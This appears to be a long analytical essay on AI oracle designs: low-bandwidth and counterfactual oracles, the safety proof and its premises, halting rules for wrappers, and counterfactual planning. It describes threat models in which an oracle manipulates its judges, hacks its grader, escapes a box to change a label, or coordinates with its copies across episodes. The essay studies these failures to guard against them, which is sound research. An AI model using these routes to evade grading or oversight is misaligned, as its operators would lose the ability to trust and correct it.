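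An entry in *Contest* relies on a similar assumption, that random draws from even a small portion of the allowed answers are safe. It treats each doubling of the oracle's freedom to choose as one more bit of pressure on the world. The entrant warned against repeatedly raising the allowance until the oracle answers. If the oracle can cooperate with itself across episodes, it could use each bit to make people grant it the next.

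### Letting the oracle choose a course of action

Wei Dai's contest entry "Consequentialist" puts a low-bandwidth oracle directly in charge of a decision. People list possible courses of action, and the oracle picks the one with the best consequences. They carry it out, and judges later reward the oracle according to how good they think the consequences were. Dai remarked that this more or less covers all his other low-bandwidth entries, which included choosing neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster and finding the worst bug in a piece of software.

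Another participant objected that the oracle might favour futures in which the judges are no longer in charge. Suppose a hostile AI is about to arise, and one course on the list would stop it. The grateful judges would give that course 0.9. Under another course, the hostile AI wins, takes over the grading and sets the reward to 1, so the oracle recommends that one. The oracle only has to predict who will do the grading. It doesn't need to have built the hostile AI, communicate with it, or care about anything beyond the current episode.

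The objection depends on the victorious AI rewarding the oracle. It might, if it wanted oracles to expect such rewards and help it come to power. But the same weakness exists without a hostile AI, because a course of action could make the judges richer or give its supporters control over what the judges read. Waiting longer lets the judges see more of the consequences, but it also gives the consequences more time to affect the judges.

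A human-written list helps only if no course on it leads to captured judges, and people would ask the oracle because they can't foresee where each course leads. If each of 32 courses independently has a 1 per cent chance of leading to captured judges, there is about a 27 per cent chance that at least one does. An oracle that can identify such a course will pick it, whereas someone choosing at random would run only a 1 per cent risk.

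For questions of this kind, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest comparing the oracle's choice with a random one. To find the most promising research project, for example, people would fund both and reward the oracle by how much better its choice does. The oracle then gets no extra reward in a year when every project does well. However, the people judging the projects might still prefer the oracle's choice because it has won them over, even if it did no better.

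In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong split the low-bandwidth prize between two narrower ideas. One was Dai's proposal to ask an oracle where to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress or being planned. The answer is a set of coordinates and a type of place, such as a basement or a browser history. Picking out one square metre of the Earth's surface takes about 49 bits, so an answer that precise is about as long as ten of the 5-bit answers.

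The other winner, William_S, suggested using an oracle to criticise plans for building a safe AI. People list possible lines of criticism, the oracle picks one, and they spend a fixed time on it and on another picked at random. The oracle is rewarded if they judge its choice more useful. Its answer only directs people's attention, so they can still reject whatever they find. But over many rounds, the oracle would choose much of what a research team thinks about. Another entrant with a similar proposal admitted that this kind of grading rewards apparent insight, which may differ from real insight.

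### A long message from short answers

sandfort, another entrant, proposed a way to recover a long answer from a chain of oracles that each give a short one. The scheme borrows erasure from the counterfactual design, a random event in which nobody sees the oracle's answer. When an erasure happens, people pick an answer l from the list at random and measure the reward R(l) that it earns. The oracle, whose hidden answer was o, then receives:

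R′(o) = R(l) if o = l, and −∞ otherwise

This formula fails if taken literally. With 32 answers, the oracle's choice differs from the random one 31 times in 32, so every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity and the oracle has no reason to prefer any of them. Replacing −∞ with 0 fixes this, because the expected reward after an erasure is then 1/32 of the expected value of R(o), which is highest for the best answer.

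sandfort conceded that this makes a single oracle no safer. The advantage is that people almost never have to grade an answer, so they can put many questions in a row. In sandfort's example, each oracle in the chain adds a piece of advice on how to make a better computer processor. If an erasure interrupts the chain, people try to build a processor from the advice so far, and its performance becomes the score. Otherwise they end up with the whole message. With an erasure chance of one in a thousand per answer, a chain of 200 gets through uninterrupted about 82 per cent of the time.

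However, feedback becomes very scarce, which would be a serious problem for any system that has to learn from its rewards. The random answer matches the oracle's only once in 32 erasures, so an oracle would earn a reward for a matching answer about once in 32,000 questions.

sandfort argued that the assembled message would be much safer than an equally long answer from a single oracle. There is a good reason to think so. Each oracle's score depends on the advice up to and including its own piece, so it gains nothing by preparing the ground for a later one. A harmful message could emerge only if every piece of it were also the best choice at its own step. But the scheme needs partial advice to have some value of its own. Half a processor design may be as useless as half a combination, in which case the early oracles have nothing to aim for.

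The chain also loses the protection of a short list, since the final message can be any of 32²⁰⁰ possibilities. Its safety now depends on each oracle valuing only its own reward. In a discussion of a different contest entry, one participant pointed out that this would be hard to check, because a system that values its copies' rewards as much as its own could look almost identical in tests to one that values only its own.

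## The counterfactual oracle and the proof of its safety

A lottery decides what happens to each answer a counterfactual oracle gives. Most answers go to the people who asked. A few go unread to an automatic grader, and the oracle can earn a reward only for these. Armstrong calls this second outcome erasure. Because the oracle's safety depends on this arrangement rather than on limiting how much it can say, its answers may be any length.

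### One question from start to finish

Suppose the operators want to know how much profit a company will make this quarter. They first define the quantity F precisely enough for a machine to measure it later, for example as the profit in the company's official accounts. The oracle answers with a number o, which goes into a sealed store. A random device then triggers the erasure event E with a small probability ε, say one in a hundred.

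If E doesn't happen, the oracle immediately gets a reward of 0 and the operators shut it down, which ends the episode. Only then do they read o. If E happens, nobody reads o. The machine waits for the accounts, compares the profit with the stored answer and gives the oracle its score. The whole rule is:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is the formula for the score.

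In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong (2017) presents the danger as a problem in cryptography. Alice asks the questions, and Eve sees everything Alice reads. If Eve learns a secret key K, the oracle gets the maximum reward. The key stands for an argument of unknown length that would persuade Alice to release the oracle. A counterfactual oracle could easily put K in its answer, but it would gain nothing, because either the answer is erased and Eve never sees it, or the reward is fixed at 0 before she does.

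### Scores that make honesty the best policy

The grader needs a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts under which the honest forecast has the highest expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution, and call a rule strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. Armstrong's oracle gives a single number, so the honest forecast is the expected value of F. He uses scores of the form:

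S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

The function g can be any smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere, and g′ is its slope. If m is the expected value of F, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so the expected score is at most g(m), and it equals g(m) only if o = m.

With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)². The oracle can't influence F after an erasure, so the operators can drop the F² and penalise the squared error. The choice of score matters because penalising the absolute error would make the median the best answer instead of the mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) reviews a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that essentially only scores of Armstrong's form make the mean the best forecast. Squared error, up to a constant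 factor, is the only one of these that depends solely on the size of the error.

### The proof

To avoid confusion with the event E, write 𝔼 for an expected value. The oracle's expected reward for an answer o is:

𝔼(R | o) = P(E | o) · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E, o) + P(not E | o) · 0

The second term is zero because read answers earn nothing. In the first term, P(E | o) is just ε, since the random device ignores the answer. The answer also has no effect on F after an erasure, because nobody has seen it. This leaves:

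𝔼(R | o) = ε · 𝔼(S(F, o) | E)

Multiplying by ε doesn't change which answer is best. Because S is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is o = 𝔼(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. This value doesn't depend on o, so the oracle can't raise its reward by making a forecast come true.

In the earlier example, the company's profit is 6 without a forecast and 4.2 plus 60 per cent of the forecast if the oracle publishes one. If the operators penalised the squared error of published forecasts, the answer 6 would receive a penalty of 1.8² = 3.24, because the profit would be 7.8, while the answer 10.5 would receive none. Under the counterfactual rule with ε = 0.01, the answer 6 has no penalty and 10.5 has an expected penalty of 0.01 × 4.5² = 0.2025, so the honest answer, 6, is better for the oracle.

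The margin shrinks with ε. If erasures happen once in a million questions, the answer 10.5 lowers the reward by only about 0.00002 on average. A perfect maximiser would still avoid it, but a system that learns from experience would learn very little from such a small difference.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing arrows for the causal links between the answer, the state of the world and the reward. An agent can have an incentive to influence the world only if a path of arrows leads from the world to its reward. When people read the answer, the reward is always 0, so no such path exists and the oracle has no incentive. When the machine grades the answer, the path exists, but no arrow leads from the answer to the world, so the oracle has the incentive but lacks the ability. Safety in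 the graded case therefore depends entirely on the answer having no effect on the world.

### Five premises

The proof needs all of the following claims to be true:

1. The grader cannot be manipulated. The reward depends only on the stored answer and the true value of F.
2. The oracle cares only about its reward in this episode.
3. After an erasure, nothing that reveals the answer reaches the world.
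4. The oracle cannot predict or influence the erasure.
5. A machine can measure F in the world where the erasure happened.

The second premise rules out an oracle that accepts a reward of 0 in one episode so that its readers will help it, or a copy of it, in a later one. The scoring formula alone can't make a system indifferent to later episodes, and whether training can is a separate question.

For the third premise, Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) gives an exact condition. For any two predictions p and p′,

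P(next observation | history, erasure, p) = P(next observation | history, erasure, p′)

A technician who glances at the store would violate this condition, and so would a second oracle that repeats the lost answer. Alice could also violate it by immediately asking the same question again, so Armstrong tells her to wait until the episode is over.

Leaks could also make the choice between scoring formulas matter, because the formulas are equivalent only as long as the oracle has no influence on F. Suppose the answer about the company always leaks after an erasure, so that the profit responds to it. With the squared-error penalty, the oracle announces 10.5. If the operators had left the F² out of the formula, the score would be 8.4o + 0.2o², which grows without limit as o increases, and the oracle would announce the largest number it could.

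The fourth premise is that the oracle can neither predict nor influence the erasure. If it can tell that an erasure won't happen, for example because the device uses the last digit of a clock the oracle can see, every answer scores 0 and the oracle has no incentive to answer honestly. If it can influence the device, it may also have a preference about being read. Suppose the profit when the answer is unread has a standard deviation of 1. Even the honest answer then has an expected score of −1 under the squared-error penalty, whereas a read answer scores 0, so the oracle would rather be read. Adding 10 to every graded score would make it prefer erasure. Neither preference does any harm if the oracle can't influence the device.

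### What the operators can ask

Because of the fifth premise, the operators have to define F precisely in advance. The question "Will the merger go well?" works only if a machine can look up the result. Armstrong allows people to help measure F, but they must enter their judgements calmly during an erasure, without knowing what the oracle predicted.

Many questions fit this form. To ask for the probability of an event, the operators set F to 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, since the expected value of F is then the probability. They can also ask several questions at once and add up the scores:

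R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ))

The counterfactual oracle's safety proof is the same for a hundred ten-digit forecasts as for one, although a hundred would be far too much output for a low-bandwidth oracle.

The oracle can choose part of the question. Suppose the operators ask on which day a strike is most likely to begin, and how likely that day is. The oracle names a day x and a probability o, and the grader scores o against whether the strike began on day x. Armstrong requires the curve g to be increasing here. If day x has probability p, the best o is p, which earns g(p) on average, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely day. Plain squared error would fail, because the oracle could name a holiday on which nobody works, give it a probability of 0 and get a perfect score. This mistake is easy to make, and the oracle would exploit it without any influence on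 the world.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, named A to Z. Each company's profit varied randomly, with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean that fell from 23 for A to −2 for Z. The oracle was a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, that predicted the profit of a randomly chosen company. If the prediction was erased, the profit did not change. Otherwise it became 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the prediction, as in the example above. The network learned only from the erased cases.

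Armstrong plotted the average squared error after erasures and the error of published predictions over the course of training. The error of published predictions started lower, because even a random prediction, once published, moves the profit towards itself. Training reduced the error after erasures, but the error of published predictions never fell below a certain minimum.

The size of the gap follows from the set-up. A network that starts by answering about 0 has an average squared error of roughly 168 when its answers are erased and 82 when they are published. If it learns every company's mean profit perfectly, the error falls to 1 after erasures, which is just the random variation, and to about 15.5 after publication. Armstrong remarks that the oracle can never be right in public unless the profit is 0. This is true of an oracle that reports the profit a company would make if the forecast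 were not published, but a published forecast of 1.75 times that profit would come true. For a company that would have made 6, that forecast is 10.5.

A predictor that always gave this self-confirming answer would have a published error of only 0.49, so anyone who judged the two predictors by their public record would pick the wrong one. Operators of a counterfactual oracle have to check its accuracy on erased answers, which are rare by design.

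The experiment confirms that training a network on predictions nobody read teaches it to forecast what would happen if nobody read its prediction. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because a network this small doesn't represent the fact that anyone reads its output.

### The oracle as a supervised learner

Supervised learning trains a system on examples that come with the correct answer, called a label. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) argues that a counterfactual oracle is a special case of this method. An erasure means that the current question has become a training example.

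When a question is chosen for training, the system's answer stays in protected storage. People or instruments then produce the label with access to the question but not the answer, so the answer can't affect the label. A program measures the distance between the answer and the label and adjusts the system to reduce it. If the question isn't chosen for training, people read the answer and the system learns nothing from what follows.

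Leaving out these cases seems better than recording a reward of 0 for them. Under the squared-error penalty, 0 is a perfect score, so a learner that received it for 99 out of 100 answers, regardless of their quality, might learn to treat all 99 as excellent.

Ordinary supervised learning also uses labels that the system can't affect. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that once people use a system trained this way, it keeps acting as if its answers had no effect on the outcome, even if they do. The counterfactual design adds continual learning and training examples drawn at random from the questions people really ask. Continual learning lets the system adapt when the world changes, although Wei Dai warns that it might behave very badly while it is still adapting.

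Wei Dai takes the argument for random sampling from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had described the same idea for human oversight in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* on Arbital. If the training questions are chosen after the learner answers, and the learner can't predict the choice, it can't distinguish them from the other questions. A learner that answers well in training must then answer well in use. Christiano expected less demanding methods to suffice in most cases and doubted that anyone would need a cryptographic random number generator. He was interested in the fact that a practical method still worked in the extreme case.

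This guarantee covers the answers but not their consequences. The learner gets the same kind of question whether or not anyone will read the answer, but people react only when they read it. Judged by the training labels, the company forecast of 6 is equally good whether or not it is published, even though publishing it leads to a profit of 7.8.

Two variants show that the lottery and the reward are not essential. In one, which Armstrong developed after a question from Christiano, the oracle has no reward function and only predicts the next observation in a sequence. After an erasure, its record includes a special message marking the erasure. The oracle always predicts what would come next if that message had just appeared.

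The other, in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), moves erasure into the oracle's planning. The oracle chooses its answer using a model of a world where nobody sees the answer, while in reality people can read every answer, so none are wasted. But the designers have to find the part of the model that represents people reading the answer and cut exactly that link, whereas actually erasing an answer stops people from reading it whether or not anyone understands the model.

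### The grader is part of the world

Wei Dai first thought that a secure system for computing a simple distance would make cheating on the score impossible. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that the grader is a physical device, so the oracle's output might affect it. Turner argued that making the device very hard to hack leaves the designers with the same problem as boxing, because they are still running a system that looks for ways to hurt them.

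Suppose the oracle has to predict Friday's water level in a river. It answers 3.2 metres, and the gauge later shows 3.5, so the squared error is 0.09. An oracle that could reach the grader's memory might replace the 0.09 with 0. It could do this even if nobody read the answer, and the proof doesn't exclude it, because the first premise is that nobody can tamper with the score in this way.

Wei Dai replied that an answer that sits in memory until a simple program compares it with an independent label should be much less dangerous than one that people read. Christiano argued that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't optimise for hacking the grader, because it changes a system step by step to reduce its error on the examples. A system that hacked the grader anyway would escape further correction, but so would one that interfered with its training in any other way. He therefore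 saw Turner's worry as part of the more general problem of inner alignment, which is making sure that training produces a system with the intended aim.

Wei Dai then worked out that that aim would have to be minimising the real distance between the system's answer and the label. A system with this aim won't hack the grader, whereas one that tries to minimise the number the grader computes will if it can. Both behave identically until they get a chance to hack it, so the designers can't tell from the scores which one they have.

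Training the second kind of system seemed at first to answer the objection, but Wei Dai soon noticed that such a system could also reduce the real distance by changing the label. In the river example, it could break out of its box and open a sluice until the level dropped to 3.2 metres. The designers would need a system that minimises the real distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even when it does. Wei Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and concluded that the problem was harder than it had looked.

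Christiano's reply seems right about ordinary training, in which no hack ever succeeds and so none is reinforced. It helps less with the arbitrarily superintelligent reward maximiser that Armstrong assumes. For such an oracle, the first premise depends on the hardware being secure, so the counterfactual design reduces the boxing problem instead of removing it. The reduction is still useful, because a box around an ordinary oracle must stay secure while people read its messages and act on them, whereas a grader only has to withstand an answer that no person sees.

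Someone other than the oracle could also take over the grader, as a hostile AI could take over the judges of a low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai's example is a hostile AI or government that gains control of the training data before the label arrives. Suppose a hostile group will seize the river gauge on Thursday and enter 9 metres. The answer with the best expected score is then 9. If there is no erasure, people read that answer and evacuate the town, which may be what the group wanted. Attackers have less time to do this when a question resolves within hours than when it is about the next decade. For such reasons, Wei Dai thought *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* was wrong or misleading to call both of its designs safe.

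### A forecast for a world without the forecast

If all five premises hold, an oracle asked a single isolated question is guaranteed to gain nothing from the effects of its answer, however intelligent it is and however many people read it. This does not guarantee a safe outcome. People can still misuse an accurate forecast, and a harmful message could in principle appear by accident, though the oracle would have no incentive to produce one.

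The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong considers this an advantage because the answer is easy to interpret as what would have happened without the forecast, whereas a self-confirming prediction could be almost anything unless one understands the world very well. He also suggests asking for predictions with and without the assumption of erasure, to measure how much the forecast matters. For the company, the prediction would be 6 with the assumption and 10.5 without it. The second prediction brings back the original problem, so it would be safer not to publish it.

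For warnings, the right question to ask an oracle is what would happen if no one read its answer. Suppose a city wants to know how many people will catch measles this winter, and the oracle answers 900. The city vaccinates its schools, and only 40 people fall ill. The forecast didn't come true, which is what the city wanted. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that defeat themselves. An oracle that had to be correct after people read its answer would avoid saying 900, because the vaccinations that followed would make that number wrong.

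A counterfactual answer is less useful to someone who wants to know what will actually happen. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the assumption behind such an answer becomes false as soon as somebody reads the answer. Once an investor reads that the company will make 6, that forecast no longer holds. An investor who knows how the market responds to forecasts can correct the figure to 7.8 with simple arithmetic, but people often consult an oracle because they don't know such things.

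Heitzig would rather ask what will happen once the answer is known, and remove the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-confirming answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and the answers 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. An oracle that picks one of them is making a decision about her future. Heitzig therefore has it report a set of values chosen by a fixed mathematical rule. In simple cases, this set is the range from the value that would occur without a forecast to the self-confirming value that repeated correction would reach. For the company's profit, the corrections run from 6 to 7.8, then 8.88, and eventually approach 10.5. The oracle would therefore report the range from 6 to 10.5, provided that people respond to a range much as they would to a number within it.

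## Hiding answers in the middle of a run

The safety proof for the counterfactual oracle covers a single question asked in isolation. A wrapper sends the oracle many questions in a row, and an erasure leaves the wrapper without an answer partway through its task.

Suppose a 200-room hotel lets a script set its prices. Once a minute, the script asks a counterfactual oracle how many rooms guests will occupy on the night 30 days ahead, then reads the answer and adjusts the price for that night. At 2.20 one afternoon, the random device triggers an erasure. The script gets no answer and leaves the price alone. The oracle's number stays in the sealed store until a machine counts the occupied rooms 30 days later.

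By 2.20 the script has already changed prices many times in response to earlier answers, and guests have booked at those prices. Armstrong's sequence-predicting oracle takes its own past predictions and erasures as given and assumes an erasure only at the current step. For the hotel, the hidden answer is therefore a forecast of what will happen given every price change up to 2.19 and no answer at 2.20, rather than a forecast for a world without the oracle. A myopic oracle can't change its earlier answers, so they give it no new reason to manipulate anyone with this one.

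### When the wrapper may ask again

A program normally retries when it gets no answer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid retrying after an erasure. If the operators respond to a first erasure E₁ by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle can anticipate this. Its best answer is then 𝔼(F | E₁), which takes into account people's reaction to the second oracle. The operators wanted 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F if nobody read either answer.

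The company from the earlier example makes a profit of 6 without a forecast and 4.2 plus 60 per cent of any published one. Suppose erasures happen 1 per cent of the time and the operators keep one second oracle in reserve. The second oracle answers 6, the profit when no forecast is published. If the first oracle's answer is erased, people read the second's 99 per cent of the time, and the profit is then 7.8. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. With two oracles in reserve, its best answer is about 8.86. If the operators keep asking until they get an answer, the first oracle's best answer approaches the self-confirming 10.5.

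A run needs a stricter rule, because a different question can do the same damage. Suppose that at 2.21 the hotel's script asks how many visitors a trade fair will attract that week, reads the answer and raises the price. This changes the number of occupied rooms, so the hidden answer from 2.20 has to take the script's next move into account. Write Fₜ for the quantity in question at step t, Eₜ for an erasure at that step and hₜ₋₁ for the history before it. The oracle reports:

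𝔼(Fₜ | hₜ₋₁, Eₜ)

This is an average over all the answers the wrapper might later receive from the oracle. It equals the forecast for a world with no further answers only if the wrapper follows a halting rule. Under this rule, after an erasure at step t, the wrapper submits no question whose answer could affect Fₜ until the machine has measured Fₜ and graded the stored answer.

Halting also stops the oracle from using later answers to make a stored forecast come true. Suppose the stored forecast is 140 rooms, and the oracle gets another question while it waits for the grade. If it cares about the pending grade, it could use the new answer to push the number of guests towards 140. An oracle that values only the grade for its latest answer wouldn't do this, but halting means that the operators don't have to rely on the oracle having that preference. Armstrong's rules for *Contest* likewise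 allow one call per episode and no further questions until the episode ends. In his example about Google's share price a month ahead, programmers who don't see the answer must not put the question to any oracle for a month.

The operators also have to keep the hidden answer out of the history they feed to the oracle. Otherwise a later answer could repeat it, and people would read it.

None of this applies once people have read an answer. That episode is already over, so the wrapper can submit the same question again immediately.

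### What the halts cost

With an erasure rate of 1 per cent, a run of 100 calls has a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finishing without an erasure. For a run of 1,000 calls, the chance is about one in 23,000.

The hotel's script makes one call a minute, so it works for about 100 minutes on average and then waits 30 days. It gets through roughly 1,200 questions a year instead of more than 500,000. If the oracle needs a thousand graded answers to learn its job, it will take about 82 years to get them. A system that learns only from erasures could plausibly need that many. Armstrong and O'Rourke's small network had to learn just 26 profits, and their plot of its progress has a mark for every 500 erased episodes.

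A lower erasure rate makes the halts rarer. If calls are c minutes apart, the erasure rate is ε and each halt lasts H minutes, the wrapper works for a fraction c/(c + εH) of the time. For the hotel, this gives:

| Erasure rate | Average working time before a halt | Share of time working | Graded answers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 minutes | 0.2% | 12.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 hours | 2.3% | 11.9 |
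| 1 in 10,000 | 7 days | 19% | 9.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69 days | 70% | 3.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 694 days | 96% | 0.5 |

The oracle can get at most about 12 graded answers a year, even if the operators erase every answer, because each one takes 30 days to grade. An erasure rate of 1 per cent is a poor choice at this pace of calls. Reducing it to one in 10,000 makes the script about 80 times as productive, and the oracle gets only two fewer graded answers a year. Below that, the loss of feedback becomes serious. At one in a million, the oracle gets a graded answer about every two years, and the hotel trade could change a great deal in between.

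In Christiano's account of the same method on Arbital, labelling is the main burden. People can't label every case by hand, so they label a small random fraction. For a wrapper with a long horizon, labelling may take almost no effort, since a machine can count occupied rooms, but the halt means losing a month of work.

Shorter horizons help much more. If the script requests only a forecast of the next minute's bookings, the machine can grade a hidden answer before the next call. The script then works 99 per cent of the time, and a thousand erasures take about 69 days. Answers from Armstrong's sequence-predicting version can also be graded before the next call, because it predicts only one observation ahead. But the hotel can learn little from the next minute's bookings about whether it will be full next month.

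A compromise is to have the oracle predict what the hotel's booking software will estimate tomorrow for next month's occupancy. Each halt then lasts a day, and a thousand erasures take about three years. But the oracle is now predicting the software's estimate rather than the actual occupancy, so if the software counts group bookings that usually fall through, the oracle will learn to count them too.

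The operators can also batch their questions, since Armstrong and O'Rourke allow one erasure to cover any number of them. Suppose a hotel chain sends 1,000 questions about different hotels and room types in one daily batch. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, it works for 100 days on average, then waits for 30, and every halt produces 1,000 graded answers. But the script has to write all 1,000 questions before it reads any answers, so it can respond to what it learns only once a day. The graded answers also all come from the same month. If a rail strike keeps guests away, it distorts all of them, and the oracle learns less than it would from 1,000 separate months.

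The halting rule allows unrelated questions, so the chain could keep pricing its hotels in Oslo while it waits for a result from Lisbon. But someone would have to judge that the two are unrelated, and they are related if a traveller might choose between the two cities. An operator who isn't sure has to halt everything.

### The hidden world and the world of the run

Armstrong warned in *Contest* that a counterfactual oracle's answer might not mean anything real to its users, because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit". For a single question, the two worlds differ in whether anyone read one answer, but in a run they also differ in everything the wrapper does afterwards. The oracle describes a world in which the script stopped at 2.20 and did nothing more for a month, while the script that reads the answer keeps adjusting prices.

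Suppose the hotel would fill 140 rooms if the price stayed the same, and 190 if the script kept working. The oracle answers 140. If the kitchen orders breakfast for 140 rooms, the guests in 50 rooms will get no breakfast. The halting rule makes the hidden world easier to interpret, but it makes this problem worse because it removes the later answers that the real world will contain.

The answer of 140 is useful for setting the price. Suppose the script lowers the price by one euro whenever the forecast is below 190, and each reduction fills two more rooms. After 25 reductions the forecast is 190, and the script stops. The price then stays where it is, as the oracle assumed, so the last forecast is right for the kitchen as well. The oracle's assumption matches what happens once the wrapper has nothing left to change, so a wrapper that keeps making changes doesn't get this benefit.

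The operators can also narrow the gap by choosing what happens during a halt. If the hotel's old pricing program takes over, the hidden world will look more like an ordinary month than if prices freeze. This works only if the hotel switches to the old program after every erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly point out that people can learn from the oracle whether a medical treatment will work only if they test the treatment when an erasure occurs.

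One entry in *Contest* deals with the gap by delaying the answer. Investors trade on one oracle's forecasts of share prices, which become less accurate as their own trades move the market. A second oracle predicts when the remaining forecasts will be too inaccurate to use, and a program sends the investors an alert at that time. If there is an erasure, no alert arrives, and at the end of the episode the investors enter the time at which they would have wanted it. They don't know about the erasure until then, so the hidden world and the real one are the same up to the moment of the alert. After an erasure, however, people keep trading on bad forecasts until the episode ends. The method also works better for warnings than for a script that needs an answer every minute.

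### Preparing for a debate

Wei Dai's contest entry "Debate prep" is a small example of a complete run. A campaign team asks a counterfactual oracle to predict a future debate, for example as a transcript. The team uses the prediction to prepare its candidate, then asks for a new prediction of the same debate. It repeats this until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs. Wei Dai won the prize for questions to a counterfactual oracle. Armstrong also praised an "interesting iterated Oracle idea" of his in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, probably referring to this entry.

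Suppose the first transcript shows the candidate losing badly on pensions. The team spends two days on pensions and asks again. In the second transcript, the candidate handles pensions well but has no answer on housing, so the team works on housing. After an erasure, the team must stop asking and send the candidate into the debate with the preparation done so far. A program then compares the real debate with the hidden transcript. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, the team has about an 82 per cent chance of getting through 20 rounds without an erasure.

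The difference between the two worlds does little harm here. Each transcript describes the debate that would take place if preparation stopped at that point, which is what the team needs to know to decide what to work on next. When the team sees a win and stops, the only remaining difference is that the candidate has read the last transcript, which could still matter if the candidate starts reciting it.

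A bigger problem is that the team stops when it likes the result. Suppose the oracle gives five transcripts per round, drawn at random from the ways the debate might go, and the team stops when the candidate wins all five. A candidate whose real chance of winning stays at 50 per cent will pass each round one time in 32. Over 20 rounds, the chance of passing at least once is about 47 per cent. The team could guard against this by asking for a fresh set of transcripts before it trusts the result.

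The oracle gains nothing from either candidate's victory, but the run is still directed at winning, because the team discards every preparation that loses and keeps going until one wins. If the winning preparation is a false accusation that the opponent can't disprove on stage, honest forecasts have led the team to it. A human team can refuse to use the accusation, but a script that generates preparations and tests them against the oracle would accept it unless someone had written a rule against it.

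### Erasure inside the planning model

The halts would be unnecessary if the oracle could assume that the wrapper gets no answer now or at any later step. Random erasures can't provide training examples for this assumption, because at a rate of 1 per cent, even ten erasures in a row happen only once in 10²⁰ attempts. Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead builds the assumption into the oracle's model of the world.

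Holtman's oracle can only display text on a screen. It records what it displays and what happens next, and a learning system uses this record to build a model of how the world responds. The oracle uses the model to construct what Holtman calls a planning world, which starts from the present situation, except that the people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle scores each possible answer by how well it matches the future of the planning world, then displays the best one on the real screen. Because the scoring happens inside the model, the hotel's script never has to wait.

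The change replaces most of the premises behind the original proof. The design doesn't need a protected physical grader, a secret stored answer or unpredictable erasures. The oracle is indifferent to later episodes by construction because the planning world contains only one reward, although this assumes that the finished system plans as its designers specified. The designers no longer need a machine that measures F in the real world before scoring an answer, but they do need to find F in the model.

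In return, the design depends entirely on the accuracy of the learned model. Holtman requires "reasonable" learning, meaning that after some time the model approximates the real world well enough. The designers decide what counts as well enough, for example a minimum score on a benchmark. This requirement is hard to meet for an oracle that always answers, because its record contains no blank screens. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to some other question, which told them as little about the current one as a blank screen would. That could work for an oracle that answers unrelated questions from the public, but the hotel's script asks about the same rooms every minute, so the oracle's record contains almost no such occasions.

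A model can also fit the record perfectly and still be wrong about blank screens. Holtman points out that a model may ignore the action it is given and instead compute the system's output from a representation of the system's hardware. Its predictions are correct as long as the real system behaves normally. With an oracle, the people in the planning world would then go on reading answers even though the designers have specified a blank screen, and the forecast could become self-confirming again. Holtman expects that a preference for simpler models will usually prevent such errors if the record is large enough, especially if it includes some random actions.

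For this oracle, a random action could be a real blank screen, which is an erasure. The model can learn from how people behave in the next minute, so the script loses only one answer, instead of the month of answers lost to an original erasure. But to forecast a month of silence, the model has to combine some 43,000 one-minute predictions, and small errors can add up. Armstrong and O'Rourke's halts lose the whole month because they let the silence actually happen, and the grade at the end would expose such an error.

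Holtman's design seems the more practical of the two for a fast wrapper, provided that the operators test the model against at least a few real silent periods. It doesn't make the answers more relevant, since a month of blank screens creates the same hidden world as a month-long halt, and the hotel's kitchen would still order too few breakfasts. Like the halting rule, it binds only the operators' own wrapper. Holtman notes that the first oracle's answers become harder to interpret and use if people in the planning world routinely turn to a second oracle when the first one's screen is blank.

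## Oracles that predict one another

After an erasure, an operator can stop its own wrapper but not a competitor's. If another firm's oracle forecasts the same quantity, people who get no answer from the first oracle will read the other's. The hidden answer is then scored in a world that still contains a forecast.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, describes the problem with an example in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle assumes that nobody will see its own answer but that people will see DeepMind's, and DeepMind's oracle assumes the reverse. If either oracle gives an answer that people's reaction would make false, the other will account for that reaction and answer differently. The two oracles can therefore settle only on a self-confirming prediction.

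### Two forecasts of one profit

The example of the company that makes 6 without a forecast shows how this happens. Armstrong and O'Rourke published it with a single oracle. This report extends it to investors who see two forecasts and respond to the average.

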